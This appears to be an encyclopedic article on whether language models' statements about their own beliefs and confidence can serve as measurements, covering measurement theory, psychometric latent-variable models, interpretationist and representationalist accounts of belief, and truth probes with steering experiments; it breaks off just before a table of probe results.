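# Whether Language Models' Self-Reports of Belief Can Measure Their Internal States

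## What a self-report is and what makes something a measurement

In research on large language models, a self-report is a model's statement about its own beliefs, confidence, preferences or inner processing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often say that a claim seems true to them, that they are fairly sure of an answer, or that they would rather not do a task. Researchers and companies use these statements as evidence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) points out that evaluators who define or measure deception already assume something about what a model believes. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has committed to holding a "retirement" interview with each model it withdraws and recording the model's preferences. Whether self-reports are good evidence depends on whether they can measure something,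 and on what they measure.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), called the context, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The context includes the user's question, anything earlier in the conversation and, in most products, instructions from the company that the user never sees. The computation runs through many layers of simple units, and the model's weights are the strengths of the connections between these units. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed during a conversation. The activations are the numbers that the units take on as the model processes a text, so they change with every context. Nobody specifies by hand what these numbers should stand for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, gives the example of an image model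 whose first layers come to detect edges and whose deeper layers come to detect faces. An internal representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something and that the model uses.

The last step is a random draw. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) illustrates this with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the toy model computes scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The program draws a word with those probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats the procedure. Before converting the scores to probabilities, the program can first divide them by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to nearly 0.9, while a temperature of 2 lowers it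 to about 0.5.

A model's answer is one draw from a distribution, so the same question may get a different answer in a fresh conversation. The token probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, though they are easy to mistake for the model's confidence about the world. In Šekrst's example, a high probability for "feelings" after "As an AI language model, I don't have" shows only that the phrase is a well-established formula.

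Developers train a model in two phases. In pretraining, the network processes up to trillions of tokens of books, web pages and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its prediction of the next token. This produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well add more questions, since questions often come in lists. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with more next-token training, this time on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well. For OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published each stage separately, Šekrst puts this material at about 0.65 billion tokens, against four trillion in pretraining. Then people compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. For mathematics and code, they can also reward correct answers.

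This second phase changes how a model talks about itself. Šekrst sampled texts from a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion weights, and divided the number written in the first person as an AI by the number that mentioned an AI in the third person. The ratio rose from 0.065 for the base model to 1.95 for the finished assistant, which means that after post-training the model wrote as an AI more often than it wrote about one. Šekrst adds that nobody involved in post-training checks the model's internal states, so the preferred answer about those states is just the one that people favoured or that fit written rules. The models in that study are tiny by current standards, but the general training method is common.

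### Four kinds of self-report

Suppose an engineer describes a footbridge to a model and asks whether the bridge is safe. The model might reply in any of four ways, and something different would make each one true.

"The bridge is safe" is an assertion about the bridge. It becomes a self-report only when someone takes it as showing what the model believes. People routinely make this inference about one another. States such as believing, wanting or doubting that something is the case are called propositional attitudes. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Galileo asserts that the earth moves and so expresses the belief that it moves, assuming that he is sincere and understands what he says. It is much less clear how far these assumptions hold for a language model.

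Taken literally, "I believe that the bridge is safe" is a claim about the speaker. When a model says it, the claim is true if the model has that belief and false if it doesn't, whether or not the bridge is safe. But people often say "I believe" just to soften an assertion, and a model trained on ordinary talk may use it the same way.

"I am 80% sure that the bridge is safe" states a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The number makes the report more informative but also easier to get wrong, because a model could consider the bridge more likely safe than not without being 80% sure.

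If a model says, "I worked out the load on the main beam and then compared it with the beam's strength," it is describing its inner processing. The description is true only if the model's computation followed those steps. A model could report its belief about the bridge correctly and still give a false account of how it formed that belief.

### Measurement as a mapping into numbers

One tradition in the philosophy of science starts from physical quantities such as length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* sets out its most influential version, the representational theory of measurement. Take a collection of rigid rods. Anyone can lay two of them side by side to see which is longer, or join two end to end and compare the result with another rod. To measure length is to give each rod *a* a number *L(a)* such that

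*L(a)* ≥ *L(b)* exactly when *a* is at least as long as *b*, and

*L(a* joined to *b)* = *L(a)* + *L(b)*.

Such an assignment is a homomorphism, a mapping from one domain to another that preserves chosen relations. The mapping need not be one-to-one, since several rods may share one number.

The two conditions leave some freedom. If a set of numbers in inches satisfies them, so does the same set multiplied by 2.54, which gives centimetres. Adding 10 to every number would break the second condition. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four types of scale, which differ in the rescalings that lose no information about the objects. A later refinement of his scheme set apart the absolute scale, the last in this table:

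| Scale | Permitted rescaling | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | membership of unordered classes |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | Mohs hardness of minerals |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Celsius, Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | multiplying by a positive number | length, mass, kelvin |
| Absolute | none | counts, probabilities |

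A statement about measured numbers describes the objects only if it stays true under every permitted rescaling. "This rod is twice as long as that one" stays true whether the lengths are in inches or centimetres. If one cup of tea is at 60 °C and another is at 30 °C, the first number is twice the second, but the ratio is about 1.6 in Fahrenheit (140 to 86) and 1.1 in kelvin (roughly 333 to 303). The factor of two depends on the choice of the freezing point of water as zero, so it doesn't describe the tea. Comparisons of differences do stay true, since the step from 30 to 60 °C is twice the step from 30 to 45 °C in Fahrenheit as well.

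Stated confidence raises the same problem. Probabilities sit on an absolute scale, so if "80%" reports a credence, the number cannot be rescaled. But a model's figures may show only which bridges it treats as safer. They would then form an ordinal scale, on which 80 could become 60 or 95 as long as the order of the bridges stayed the same, and "twice as sure of this bridge as of that one" would be as meaningless as "twice as hot". A rating from 1 to 7 has a similar weakness, since the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 6 to 7.

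Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to evaluate AI this way, for instance by mapping the relation "is at least as capable as" among systems onto "≥" among numbers. Some philosophers go further and treat everyday attributions of belief as measurements of this kind.

### Measurement as inference from many answers

Nobody can lay two people's intelligence side by side like rods. Psychologists therefore took another route, which Borsboom and Molenaar (2015), in *Psychometrics*, describe. They posit a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that acts as the common determinant of a person's answers to several test items, and infer its value from the pattern of the answers. In one of the simplest such models, named after Georg Rasch, the probability of a correct answer is

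*P* = *e*^(*θ* − *b*) / (1 + *e*^(*θ* − *b*)),

where *θ* is the person's ability and *b* the difficulty of the item. When the two are equal the chance is one half. The model allows for noise from the start: an able person sometimes misses an easy item, and no single slip refutes it.

Smolin and Wilder carry the method over to language models. Their latent variable *z*, between 0 and 1, is the degree of belief that something is the case, for example that a patient has kidney disease. They put 16 different questions about each case, some asking for a probability or a rating, others for a decision or a bet. For a choice between two actions they assume

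logit *P*(action | *z*) = *α* + *β* · logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and *α* and *β* belong to the question. They also assume that, once *z* is given, the answers are independent of one another. This second assumption is a demanding one, because whatever makes the answers hang together then has to pass through the single number *z*.

Philosophers of measurement distinguish an instrument's reading from a measurement outcome. If a language model replies "80%" when asked how confident it is in a statement, that reply is a reading, a fact about the model's output. Concluding that the model's credence is 0.8 would be a measurement outcome, because it makes a claim about the model itself. Inferring the outcome from the reading requires assumptions about how the model produces its output.

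Two standards apply to any such procedure, reliability and validity. Reliability is how far repeated or alternative measurements of the same thing agree. Psychometricians define it as the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. Validity is how far a measurement reflects the thing it is meant to measure. Poldrack (2020), in *Working with Data*, separates the two with a personality test in which the tester records the same number whatever people answer. The results are perfectly consistent but don't measure personality. A less extreme case is more instructive for language models. Suppose a model's stated confidence rises steadily the more reassuring a bridge's description sounds. Its answers would differ from bridge to bridge, repeat well and agree with one another, but they would measure the tone of the descriptions.

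Checking reliability by repeating a measurement assumes that the object has stayed the same, but Perrier notes that AI systems change as developers retrain them. Even with fixed weights, when a model is asked a second question in the same conversation, its context already contains its first answer.

Borsboom and Molenaar concede that there is no settled account of validity. Borsboom proposes a causal one, in which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it produce variations in the results. The opposite view is the early operationalism of the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that a concept is nothing more than the operations used to measure it. Length measured by ruler and length measured by light pulse would then be two different quantities. A model's confidence when asked for a percentage and its confidence when offered a bet would also be different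 quantities, and neither measurement could be wrong. Most philosophers reject this view, partly because it leaves no room for measurement error, which is the main worry about self-reports.

Fitting a latent variable to a model's answers does not show what causes them. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical people with no theory of heat who test a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators (tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate, two hands). Five respond, so they conclude that the tea "has a temperature of 62.5%". The figure does go up with heat, but it also depends on which indicators they happened to have. The example is a criticism of benchmark scores. The paper makes a related criticism of latent-variable models fitted only to performance data, whose variables summarise a pattern without identifying its cause.

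### Three claims about a model that is 80% sure

If the model outputs "I am 80% sure that the bridge is safe," someone may draw either a weak conclusion about the model or a much stronger one.

The weakest claim, the dispositional one, is that the model tends to answer and act in a certain way. A disposition concerns what would happen under given conditions. A wine glass standing untouched on a shelf is fragile because it would break if dropped. If the dispositional claim is true, the model would give a figure near 80 when asked again in a new conversation, and would usually advise letting a few walkers cross when asked about that. The claim is false if the figures scatter between 20 and 95, or if the model advises closing such bridges as often as opening them. It must also be clear whether the claim is about the bare network or the product with its added instructions and filters, since the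 two may behave differently. Voudouris and colleagues warn against confusing the fragility of a glass with that of the glass in its protective box.

According to the latent-state claim, one underlying variable explains a model's stated probabilities, its advice and its choice of bets. Smolin and Wilder discuss a model that gives an event a probability of 60% and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1. A bet that wins two units if the bridge is safe and loses one if it is not is favourable at any credence above one third, so a refusal from a model that says 80% looks incoherent. But the refusal doesn't refute the claim, because the model may be reluctant to bet on bridges at all, and the equation above lets each question have its own threshold. The test needs many bridges, because with only one, a single number can be made to fit almost any set of replies. The claim is false if the stated probabilities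 rank one group of bridges highest, the advice another and the bets a third, so that some of the answers don't help predict the rest.

The representation claim, the strongest, is that an identifiable internal representation carries the reported content, here that the bridge is safe, and to what degree. Testing it requires looking inside the network. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the truth of a statement, from a model's activations. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs to see how its output changes. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of small open models, uses steering to reproduce a shift in the voice in which models talk about themselves. Steering matters as well as probing because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. The representation claim is false if no pattern in the activations varies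 with the model's confidence that the bridge is safe when the wording is held constant, or if every such pattern can be changed without affecting what the model says and advises. Showing that the claim is false is hard in practice because a simple probe can miss a pattern that the network stores in a complicated form.

Evidence for a weaker claim does not automatically support a stronger one. Steady answers about bridges could come from separate habits with no common variable behind them. A single variable could summarise the joint effect of many mechanisms, none of which represents the bridge's safety. None of the three claims depends on whether the bridge is actually safe, so "I am 80% sure" may be an accurate report even if the bridge collapses tomorrow.

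## The view that attributing a belief is already a form of measurement

Saying that a suitcase weighs 5 kg describes the suitcase by relating it to a number that is not part of it. Since the late 1970s, several philosophers have argued that "Ana believes that it will rain" works in much the same way. The sentence picks out the state Ana is in by relating her to a proposition (what "It will rain" and its translations have in common), which need not be part of her. If these philosophers are right, anyone who attributes a belief is already measuring something, and a language model could believe that a bridge is safe without containing anything that resembles the sentence "The bridge is safe".

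### How the analogy arose

The analogy offered a way to explain how beliefs can cause actions. Philosophers commonly treat a belief as a relation between a thinker and a proposition. Propositions, like numbers, are abstract, so they have no location and cannot cause anything. It is therefore puzzling how Ana's belief that it will rain can make her pick up an umbrella. Paul Churchland in 1979, Hartry Field in 1980 and Robert Stalnaker in 1984 pointed to physical quantities, which raise no such puzzle. "The bath is at 40 °C" also relates a thing to an abstract object, but the heat of the water warms the bather, and the number only picks out one property from an ordered family of temperatures. Stalnaker suggested that a proposition similarly picks out one mental state from a family of mental states.

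Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson took up the comparison later in the 1980s. Davidson observed that to say what a diamond weighs in carats, we need the diamond and the numbers, but we don't have to believe that carats are objects too. He thought we use our own sentences to attribute beliefs in the same way that we use numbers to state weights.

Robert Matthews turned the comparison into a theory. Matthews (1994), in *The measure of mind*, outlined an account on which attitudes are not relations, even though the sentences that attribute them look relational. His 2007 book, also called *The measure of mind*, attacks what he calls the Received View. On this view, to believe that it will rain is to have an inner sentence with that meaning, stored and used in the way typical of beliefs, much as a program might keep a line of text in a part of memory reserved for facts. Matthews does not deny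 that something inside the thinker causes the behaviour, and in a chapter of the book, *Elaboration and Explication of the Proposed Measurement‐Theoretic Account* (2007), he treats attributions as representing internal states that have real effects. But he rejects the inference from the form of the attribution to the form of the state. "Believes that it will rain" contains a sentence, but the state it picks out may have no parts that correspond to the words.

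Dresner (2006), in *A measurement theoretic account of propositions*, came to the idea from the study of language. He modelled the theory of meaning on the way we assign numbers to lengths, and used it to explain what propositions are. He has since extended the approach to decision theory, which assigns numbers to beliefs, so that one account covers both what someone believes and how strongly they believe it.

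### What the mapping preserves

To measure rods, we need relations among them that numbers can represent. It is less obvious which relations among beliefs we should represent. Order is rarely of interest, since we don't usually ask whether the belief that it will rain is greater than the belief that the shop is shut. Carr's *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction* starts from two other kinds of relation. Some states rationally exclude or require one another, and states also have typical causes and effects in the world. Sets can represent the rational relations. If two states exclude each other, the theorist assigns them sets with no common member, and if one state requires another, the set for the first must lie inside the set for the second.

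A small example shows how this works. Ana runs a market stall and can tell apart three kinds of weather: sun, cloud (grey but dry) and rain. Every evening she packs sun cream unless she has ruled out sun, a lamp unless she has ruled out cloud, and a tarpaulin unless she has ruled out rain. Let *T* be the set of possibilities that she leaves open. If she packs only the tarpaulin, *T* = {rain}. If she packs the lamp as well, *T* = {cloud, rain}. A proposition *p* is also a set of possibilities, the ones in which it is true, and an observer can say that

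Ana believes *p* exactly when *T* ⊆ *p*,

which means that *p* is true in every possibility she leaves open. Provided that she leaves at least one open, this mapping preserves the following relations:

- **Entailment.** {rain} lies inside {cloud, rain}. So if Ana believes that it will rain, she also believes that there will be no sun, and on any evening when she packs only the tarpaulin she does leave the sun cream at home.
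- **Incompatibility.** {rain} and {sun, cloud} have no common member, so *T* cannot lie inside both. Ana cannot believe that it will rain and also that it will stay dry, just as she cannot pack the tarpaulin and leave it behind.
- **Influence on action.** She packs the tarpaulin exactly when rain is in *T*. This link also depends on what she wants. A trader who didn't mind wet goods could have the same belief and pack nothing.

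The set relations alone do not connect Ana's states to the weather. An observer could write 1, 2 and 3 in place of sun, cloud and rain, or swap "sun" and "rain" throughout, and every inclusion would still hold. Carr remarks that sets of pizzas or stars would serve as well. Sets of weather possibilities are more useful because they also record what tends to cause a state. A forecast of certain rain puts Ana into the state {rain}, and a mapping that has to preserve this fact does not allow the swap. Similarly, requiring measurements of length to preserve addition as well as order left only the choice of unit.

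Now let an English and a French observer label three of Ana's states.

| Ana packs | She leaves open | English label | French label |
|---|---|---|---|
| tarpaulin | {rain} | It will rain | Il pleuvra |
| sun cream, lamp | {sun, cloud} | It will stay dry | Il ne pleuvra pas ("it will not rain") |
| lamp, tarpaulin | {cloud, rain} | There will be no sun | Le ciel sera couvert ("the sky will be overcast") |

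In the second row only the French label contains a negation, and in the third row only the English label does. The negation is a feature of the labels, as are the language and the number of words, so it would be a mistake to ask which observer has correctly located the "not" in Ana's head. Ana herself distinguishes between kinds of weather, moves from one state to another in response to forecasts, and packs accordingly. Her packing doesn't rule out that she also has inner sentences, but the attributions would be true without them.

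Labels can also be too fine-grained. "It will drizzle" and "It will pour" are different propositions, but if Ana treats all rain alike, nothing about her makes either one the right label. An observer who insists that she believes it will drizzle is claiming too much precision, like a cook who reads kitchen scales to the nearest milligram.

### When two attributions differ only in scale

W. V. Quine had argued that two schemes for translating a speaker's language could fit all the evidence equally well and still give different translations. Some philosophers concluded that, if so, there is no fact about what people mean or believe. Davidson used the comparison with measurement to reply. He pointed out that water freezes at 32 °F and also at 0 °C, and nobody infers that temperature is unreal, because the two scales record the same fact in different notation.

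Davidson gives the example of the sentence "Rome is a city in Italy". One interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to Rome. Another takes it to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and takes "is a city in Italy" to apply to whatever lies 100 miles south of an Italian city. The sentence is then true under the same conditions for both interpreters. Davidson accepts that no evidence could favour one of them, provided that each sticks to a single scheme. Reinterpreting only the name would make the sentence false, just as reading a Fahrenheit figure as Celsius gives a false temperature.

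The analogy is harder to apply to a person who consistently calls certain objects green when other people call them blue. One interpreter may say that this person is wrong about the colours, and another that the person uses "green" slightly differently and is right, so the two disagree over whether the person's belief is true. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) distinguishes this kind of indeterminacy from the kind in the Rome example and concludes that both have counterparts in measurement. The analogy is still less reassuring here, because if a model calls a bridge safe and an engineer does not, it matters a good deal whether the model is wrong about the bridge or uses "safe" more loosely. A few more questions, such as whether lorries may cross, will often separate the two readings, and in those cases the readings were not just two scales for the same belief.

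Dennett thought that two systems of attribution might both fit a person yet predict different behaviour, with nothing to show which gave the person's real beliefs. Davidson rightly answered that attributions predict nothing without a psychological theory, so a difference in prediction might come from the theory. Switching from kilograms to pounds never changes which of two bags measures as heavier. So if two accounts of a model's beliefs lead to different predictions when used with the same theory, an evaluator can test those predictions and has no reason to treat the difference as one of notation.

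Carr applies the comparison to degrees of belief. One theorist may describe a model as having a credence of 0.8 that the bridge is safe. Another may describe it as having a belief about a probability, that the bridge is 80% likely to be safe. If both descriptions fit the same evidence and tendencies to act, Carr sees no psychological difference between them. A sailor can likewise record a boat's speed and direction separately or record a single velocity combining both. So "I am 80% sure that it is safe" and "I believe that it is 80% likely to be safe" could be two reports of one state.

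This equivalence does not extend to beliefs about physical chances. Suppose someone knows that a coin favours one side by three to one but has no idea which side. The chance of heads is either 0.75 or 0.25, so the person is certain that it is not 0.5. The person's credence in heads may still be ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.5. If a model in the same position says "The probability is 0.5", it could be reporting its credence or its belief about the chance, and only the report of its credence would be correct.

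Carr denies that this view implies there is no truth about what anyone believes. A bird that flies at 20 mph also flies at about 32 km/h, and its speed is real whichever unit we use. Once we fix the system of measurement, whether the figure is right depends only on the bird's motion.

Davidson saw a limit to the comparison. Two people can agree on how numbers work before they weigh anything, but they can't agree beforehand on what their sentences mean, because reaching that agreement would already require them to interpret each other. They therefore have to keep interpreting each other without a fixed standard.

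### Having the beliefs that make best sense of behaviour

The measurement view explains what attributing a belief does, but not which systems have beliefs to measure. For that, its defenders often turn to interpretationism (also called interpretivism), which David Lewis and Davidson developed in the 1970s. In Carr's formulation, an agent's beliefs and desires are whatever an ideal interpreter would ascribe to make the best sense of the agent's dispositions to act.

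Davidson described how an interpreter could begin without knowing a speaker's language or beliefs. Suppose the speaker accepts "Il pleut" whenever rain is falling. Whether someone accepts a sentence depends both on what it means and on what the person believes, so the interpreter has one observation and two unknowns. Davidson has the interpreter assume that the speaker is broadly consistent and mostly right about obvious surroundings. "Il pleut" then probably means that it is raining. If the speaker accepts it one day while a neighbour is hosing the window, the interpreter can attribute this to a false belief.

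Dennett called his version the intentional stance. As DeVita recounts in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, the interpreter treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to pursue its goals. The interpreter can do this without conversing with the system.

Interpretationism and the measurement view fit together well, but Carr points out that a philosopher can hold either without the other. An interpretationist may think that there is only one correct set of propositions, with no choice of scale. Someone who accepts the measurement view does not need an ideal interpreter, since a car's speed does not depend on what an ideal observer would say.

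Bryan Wilder asks how well one of a language model's responses predicts its others. At one extreme, an agent's behaviour in one situation doesn't help predict its behaviour in the next, and the agent has no real beliefs. At the other, all of an agent's choices follow from a set of credences and preferences. Wilder also requires some standard of rationality, because an interpreter could explain any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires. He and Khurram Yamin test one such standard on simple decision tasks. If a model's belief sums up all its information about a bridge, then the bridge's actual condition should not help us predict what the model will do once we know the belief. Wilder reports that strong models come close to meeting such conditions, and concludes that it is useful to describe them as having beliefs for tasks like these. He recommends Goldstein and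 Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* for a fuller treatment.

On a rival view, we should no more interpret a model than we would a photocopier. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, take this view seriously and argue that even new text from a model may inherit its meaning from text that people wrote. They also find a separate difficulty for the view when a model refers to something new. Suppose a model designs a footbridge, names it and goes on using the name correctly. No earlier author referred to that bridge, so it is hard to see where the name could inherit its reference from. An interpretationist can reply that the model believes the design has certain features and uses the name to talk about it.

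Goldstein and Levinstein take a more demanding approach in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, testing for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. An interpretationist could welcome evidence about representations because it may help predict what a model will do, but would not require a model to have them in order to have beliefs.

### What a self-report is on this view

On the measurement view, when a model says "I believe that the bridge is safe," the utterance is one more piece of behaviour for the interpreter to account for. The Received View instead suggests testing the report by looking for a stored sentence that the model has read out. Suppose the model also advises walkers to cross, plans a delivery route over the bridge, and withdraws the advice on learning that a beam has cracked. The proposition that the bridge is safe accounts for all of this, so on the measurement view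 the report is correct. Now suppose the model says the same words but routes every delivery the long way round and gives the state of the bridge as its reason. Some other proposition fits its behaviour better, and the interpreter can call the report false without looking inside the network.

A report can therefore carry information without being a reading of an inner sentence. An observer could work out what weather Ana expects by watching her pack for a month, but asking her takes a few seconds because her answer states the proposition directly. Asking can replace watching only if her answers generally agree with what she packs. Experiments are needed to test whether a model's answers agree with its choices, as in Smolin and Wilder's work on a single belief behind many answers.

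The measurement view requires the dispositional claim, and it comes close to the latent-state claim where one set *T* accounts for many different choices. It does not require the representation claim, so failing to find an inner sentence would not be evidence that the model lacked the belief.

The view can still be refuted in a given case. Suppose a model plans for certain rain when asked about the tarpaulin and for certain sun when asked about the sun cream, with no new forecast in between. No non-empty *T* fits both plans. The model may have changed its mind between the questions, but if the pattern persists and the interpreter finds nothing in the contexts to explain it, there is no belief about the weather to attribute. However, people are inconsistent too, and interpretationists haven't agreed on how much inconsistency a believer may show.

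### Objections

A homomorphism only has to preserve the relations that matter in the case at hand. For beliefs, these are mostly inclusion and exclusion, which hold between propositions understood as sets of possibilities. Propositions therefore have the structure they need, even though they can't be added or ranked by size as numbers can.

Tim Crane's criticism of the analogy is harder to answer. We can give the weight of a bag of sugar as 1 kg or 2.2 lb, and it is the same weight. Crane (1992) argues in *Numbers and Propositions* that beliefs allow nothing like this choice of unit, because a different proposition means a different belief. Joseph Melia had replied that some such choices exist. If propositions are ordered lists, the belief that Rome is south of Milan could correspond to (Rome, south of, Milan) or (south of, Rome, Milan), and it makes no difference which we choose. Crane grants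 this but thinks it beside the point, since both lists represent the world as being the same way and so play the same role. Choosing between them is like choosing which set to identify with the number 3. After mathematicians have made that choice, we still have to choose between kilograms and pounds to weigh the sugar, but we have no further choice of that kind when we attribute a belief.

Crane is right about the difference, but that difference does not show that attributing a belief isn't measurement. Counting leaves no choice of unit either, and a box of six eggs is no more mysteriously related to the number six than the sugar is to the number one. Ana's case suggests why propositions would leave so little choice. The observer could swap sun and rain when the mapping had to preserve only inclusions, but not once it also had to preserve causes. The more we require an attribution to record,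 the fewer alternatives remain. Crane's argument is a bigger problem for Davidson, who needed a choice between equally good schemes to make indeterminacy less troubling. It matters little for self-reports, because Crane accepts that an Italian and a German sentence can index the same belief equally well. We therefore can't infer from a model's English report that there is an English sentence inside the model.

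Another objection starts from what it is like to have a belief. Ana knows that she expects rain without weighing evidence about her own packing, and what she knows seems to her to have the form of a sentence. Davidson answers that the sentence identifies her state without being an object that she inspects. If she sincerely says "It will rain" and knows what her words mean, she knows what she believes. Her listener may not, because the listener has to work out what she means. So other people measure her belief, using her words as part of their evidence, but she isn't measuring it when she speaks for herself.

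This reply protects human self-knowledge, but it does not automatically apply to language models. Ana's authority rests on her sincerity and her grasp of her own words, and both are in doubt when a model says "I believe". Carr also argues that if the measurement view is right, nobody, including Ana, can tell by introspection whether 80% is part of what they believe or the degree to which they believe it, because that division belongs to the system of measurement.

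The most common objection to interpretationism is that it attributes beliefs too freely. DeVita objects that we could explain a robot vacuum cleaner by saying that it wants to survey the flat for dust, or the chess computer Deep Blue by saying that it knows how to play chess, without describing what either machine is really like. DeVita also fears that people who use words such as "believe" to predict what a system will do will accept the words' implications about minds and brains. As a compromise, David Chalmers has proposed that such systems have "quasi-beliefs", which explain behaviour as beliefs do but may or may not be real beliefs. DeVita finds this proposal empty and would replace the psychological vocabulary. A state that resembles belief becomes a "B-state", in which a query draws on a base of information and yields an output with a certainty between 0 and 1. But this definition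 doesn't specify how the certainty must relate to anything else the system does, so a model that outputs a certainty of 80% and then acts as though it were 10% would seem to qualify.

Wilder's requirement gives a better reply. A system has beliefs only if its behaviour can be predicted from what it should believe and want, so a system may be perfectly predictable in other ways and have no beliefs. The measurement view adds that an attribution should record only distinctions that the system makes. A vacuum cleaner that turns back at walls and slows down over dirt may have states that correspond to "dirty here" and "clean here". Nothing it does distinguishes "there is dirt here" from "the dog has been in", so attributing the second would go beyond what its behaviour supports. Many interpretationists would accept that the machine has something like a belief in this very thin sense. Anyone who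 finds that absurd will want a further condition, usually an internal state that itself represents the dirt.

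## The view that a reported belief must match an internal representation

Representationalists hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents that thing as true and plays the role of a belief. On this view, a model's report "I believe that the bridge is safe" is true only if something in the model's activations represents the bridge as safe and the model uses that representation. Giving sensible advice about the bridge is not enough. The representation need not be an inner sentence of the kind that Matthews rejects.

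Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, work out what this view would require of a language model. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence. The tag must also help determine the output. They accept that many theories of belief need no such mechanism, but they ask for one for a practical reason, which is that the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on language models.

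Economists, for example, can pay people to state their credences honestly. Under a scheme named after Glenn Brier, someone who states a probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. A person whose credence is *c* can then expect to receive

*c*(1 − (1 − *x*)²) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *x*²),

which is greatest when *x* = *c*. With a credence of 0.8, saying "80%" earns 84 cents on average and saying "100%" earns 80. But a language model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear that it would care about it. On the other hand, researchers with access to a model's weights can read and change every number inside it, which nobody can do with a brain.

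### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Researchers usually look for a truth tag with a probe. They run many true and false statements through the model and record the activations *h* at the last word of each, since only that position has received information from the whole statement. Then they fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

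comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The probe has no access to the text. We can picture *w* as a direction in the space of activations, with *p* rising as a statement lies further along it. Whether the direction has anything to do with belief is a separate question, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for settling it. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

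Accuracy requires the decoded values to be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs, because true beliefs ought to help explain why the model performs so well. Researchers test this by scoring the probe on settled facts that were not in the probe's training set. The probe doesn't need to be accurate on every subject, just as someone interpreting a foreign speaker would start with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, before moving on to monetary policy.

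Coherence concerns how the probe's values for different statements fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should receive the same value, and the values of a statement and its negation should add up to about 1. The probe must also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the values for "even" and "odd" should still sum to 1.

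Uniformity means that one way of decoding works for every subject, so a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about plants. A representation isn't uniform if "true" lies in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model could track the truth in a different way for each subject, but we would then have no way to read its beliefs on a new one.

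The standard of use requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief, which steering can test. For example, a model asked what to take out in the rain might recommend an umbrella over a newspaper or an apple. If an experimenter pushes the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends the newspaper because it gives at least some protection, that would be evidence of use. This standard is the hardest to test, because nobody knows the overall procedure by which a model chooses its words. Better beliefs need not lead to truer statements, since true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker.

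No standard follows from the others. Each representation in this table could pass three and fail only the one named:

| Standard failed | Imagined representation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | what is true in a novel, which the model relies on as it continues the story |
| Coherence | a tag that is right about most statements but often differs between "A and B" and "B and A" |
| Uniformity | a tag that works for every subject, but with its direction reversed for numbers |
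| Use | information about a bridge that a probe can extract but that has no effect on the model's output |

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives an everyday parallel for the last row. A forecaster relies entirely on an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster gets excellent predictions by reversing the uncle's, but the reversed predictions are not what the uncle believes, because he buys shares according to his own forecasts.

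*Confidence is Not Competence* (2025) describes a possible real case. A probe could read what the paper calls a model's belief about whether a problem is solvable, for problems in mathematics, code and logic. Yet steering the models along the same direction left their final solutions unchanged. This casts doubt on whether the models use the representation, but it is not conclusive, because a model can believe a problem is solvable without knowing how to solve it. A better test would be whether steering makes a model give up sooner or state less confidence.

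### Why the early truth probes fell short

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on Facebook's OPT-6.7b. They assembled 6,084 statements, such as "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion", on six subjects, then trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. The probes did well enough to suggest that the model had a general representation of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added statements about capital cities. Their probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer.

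These statements contained hardly any negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the percentage of statements that their probes classified correctly, with the range across three layers. About half of the statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

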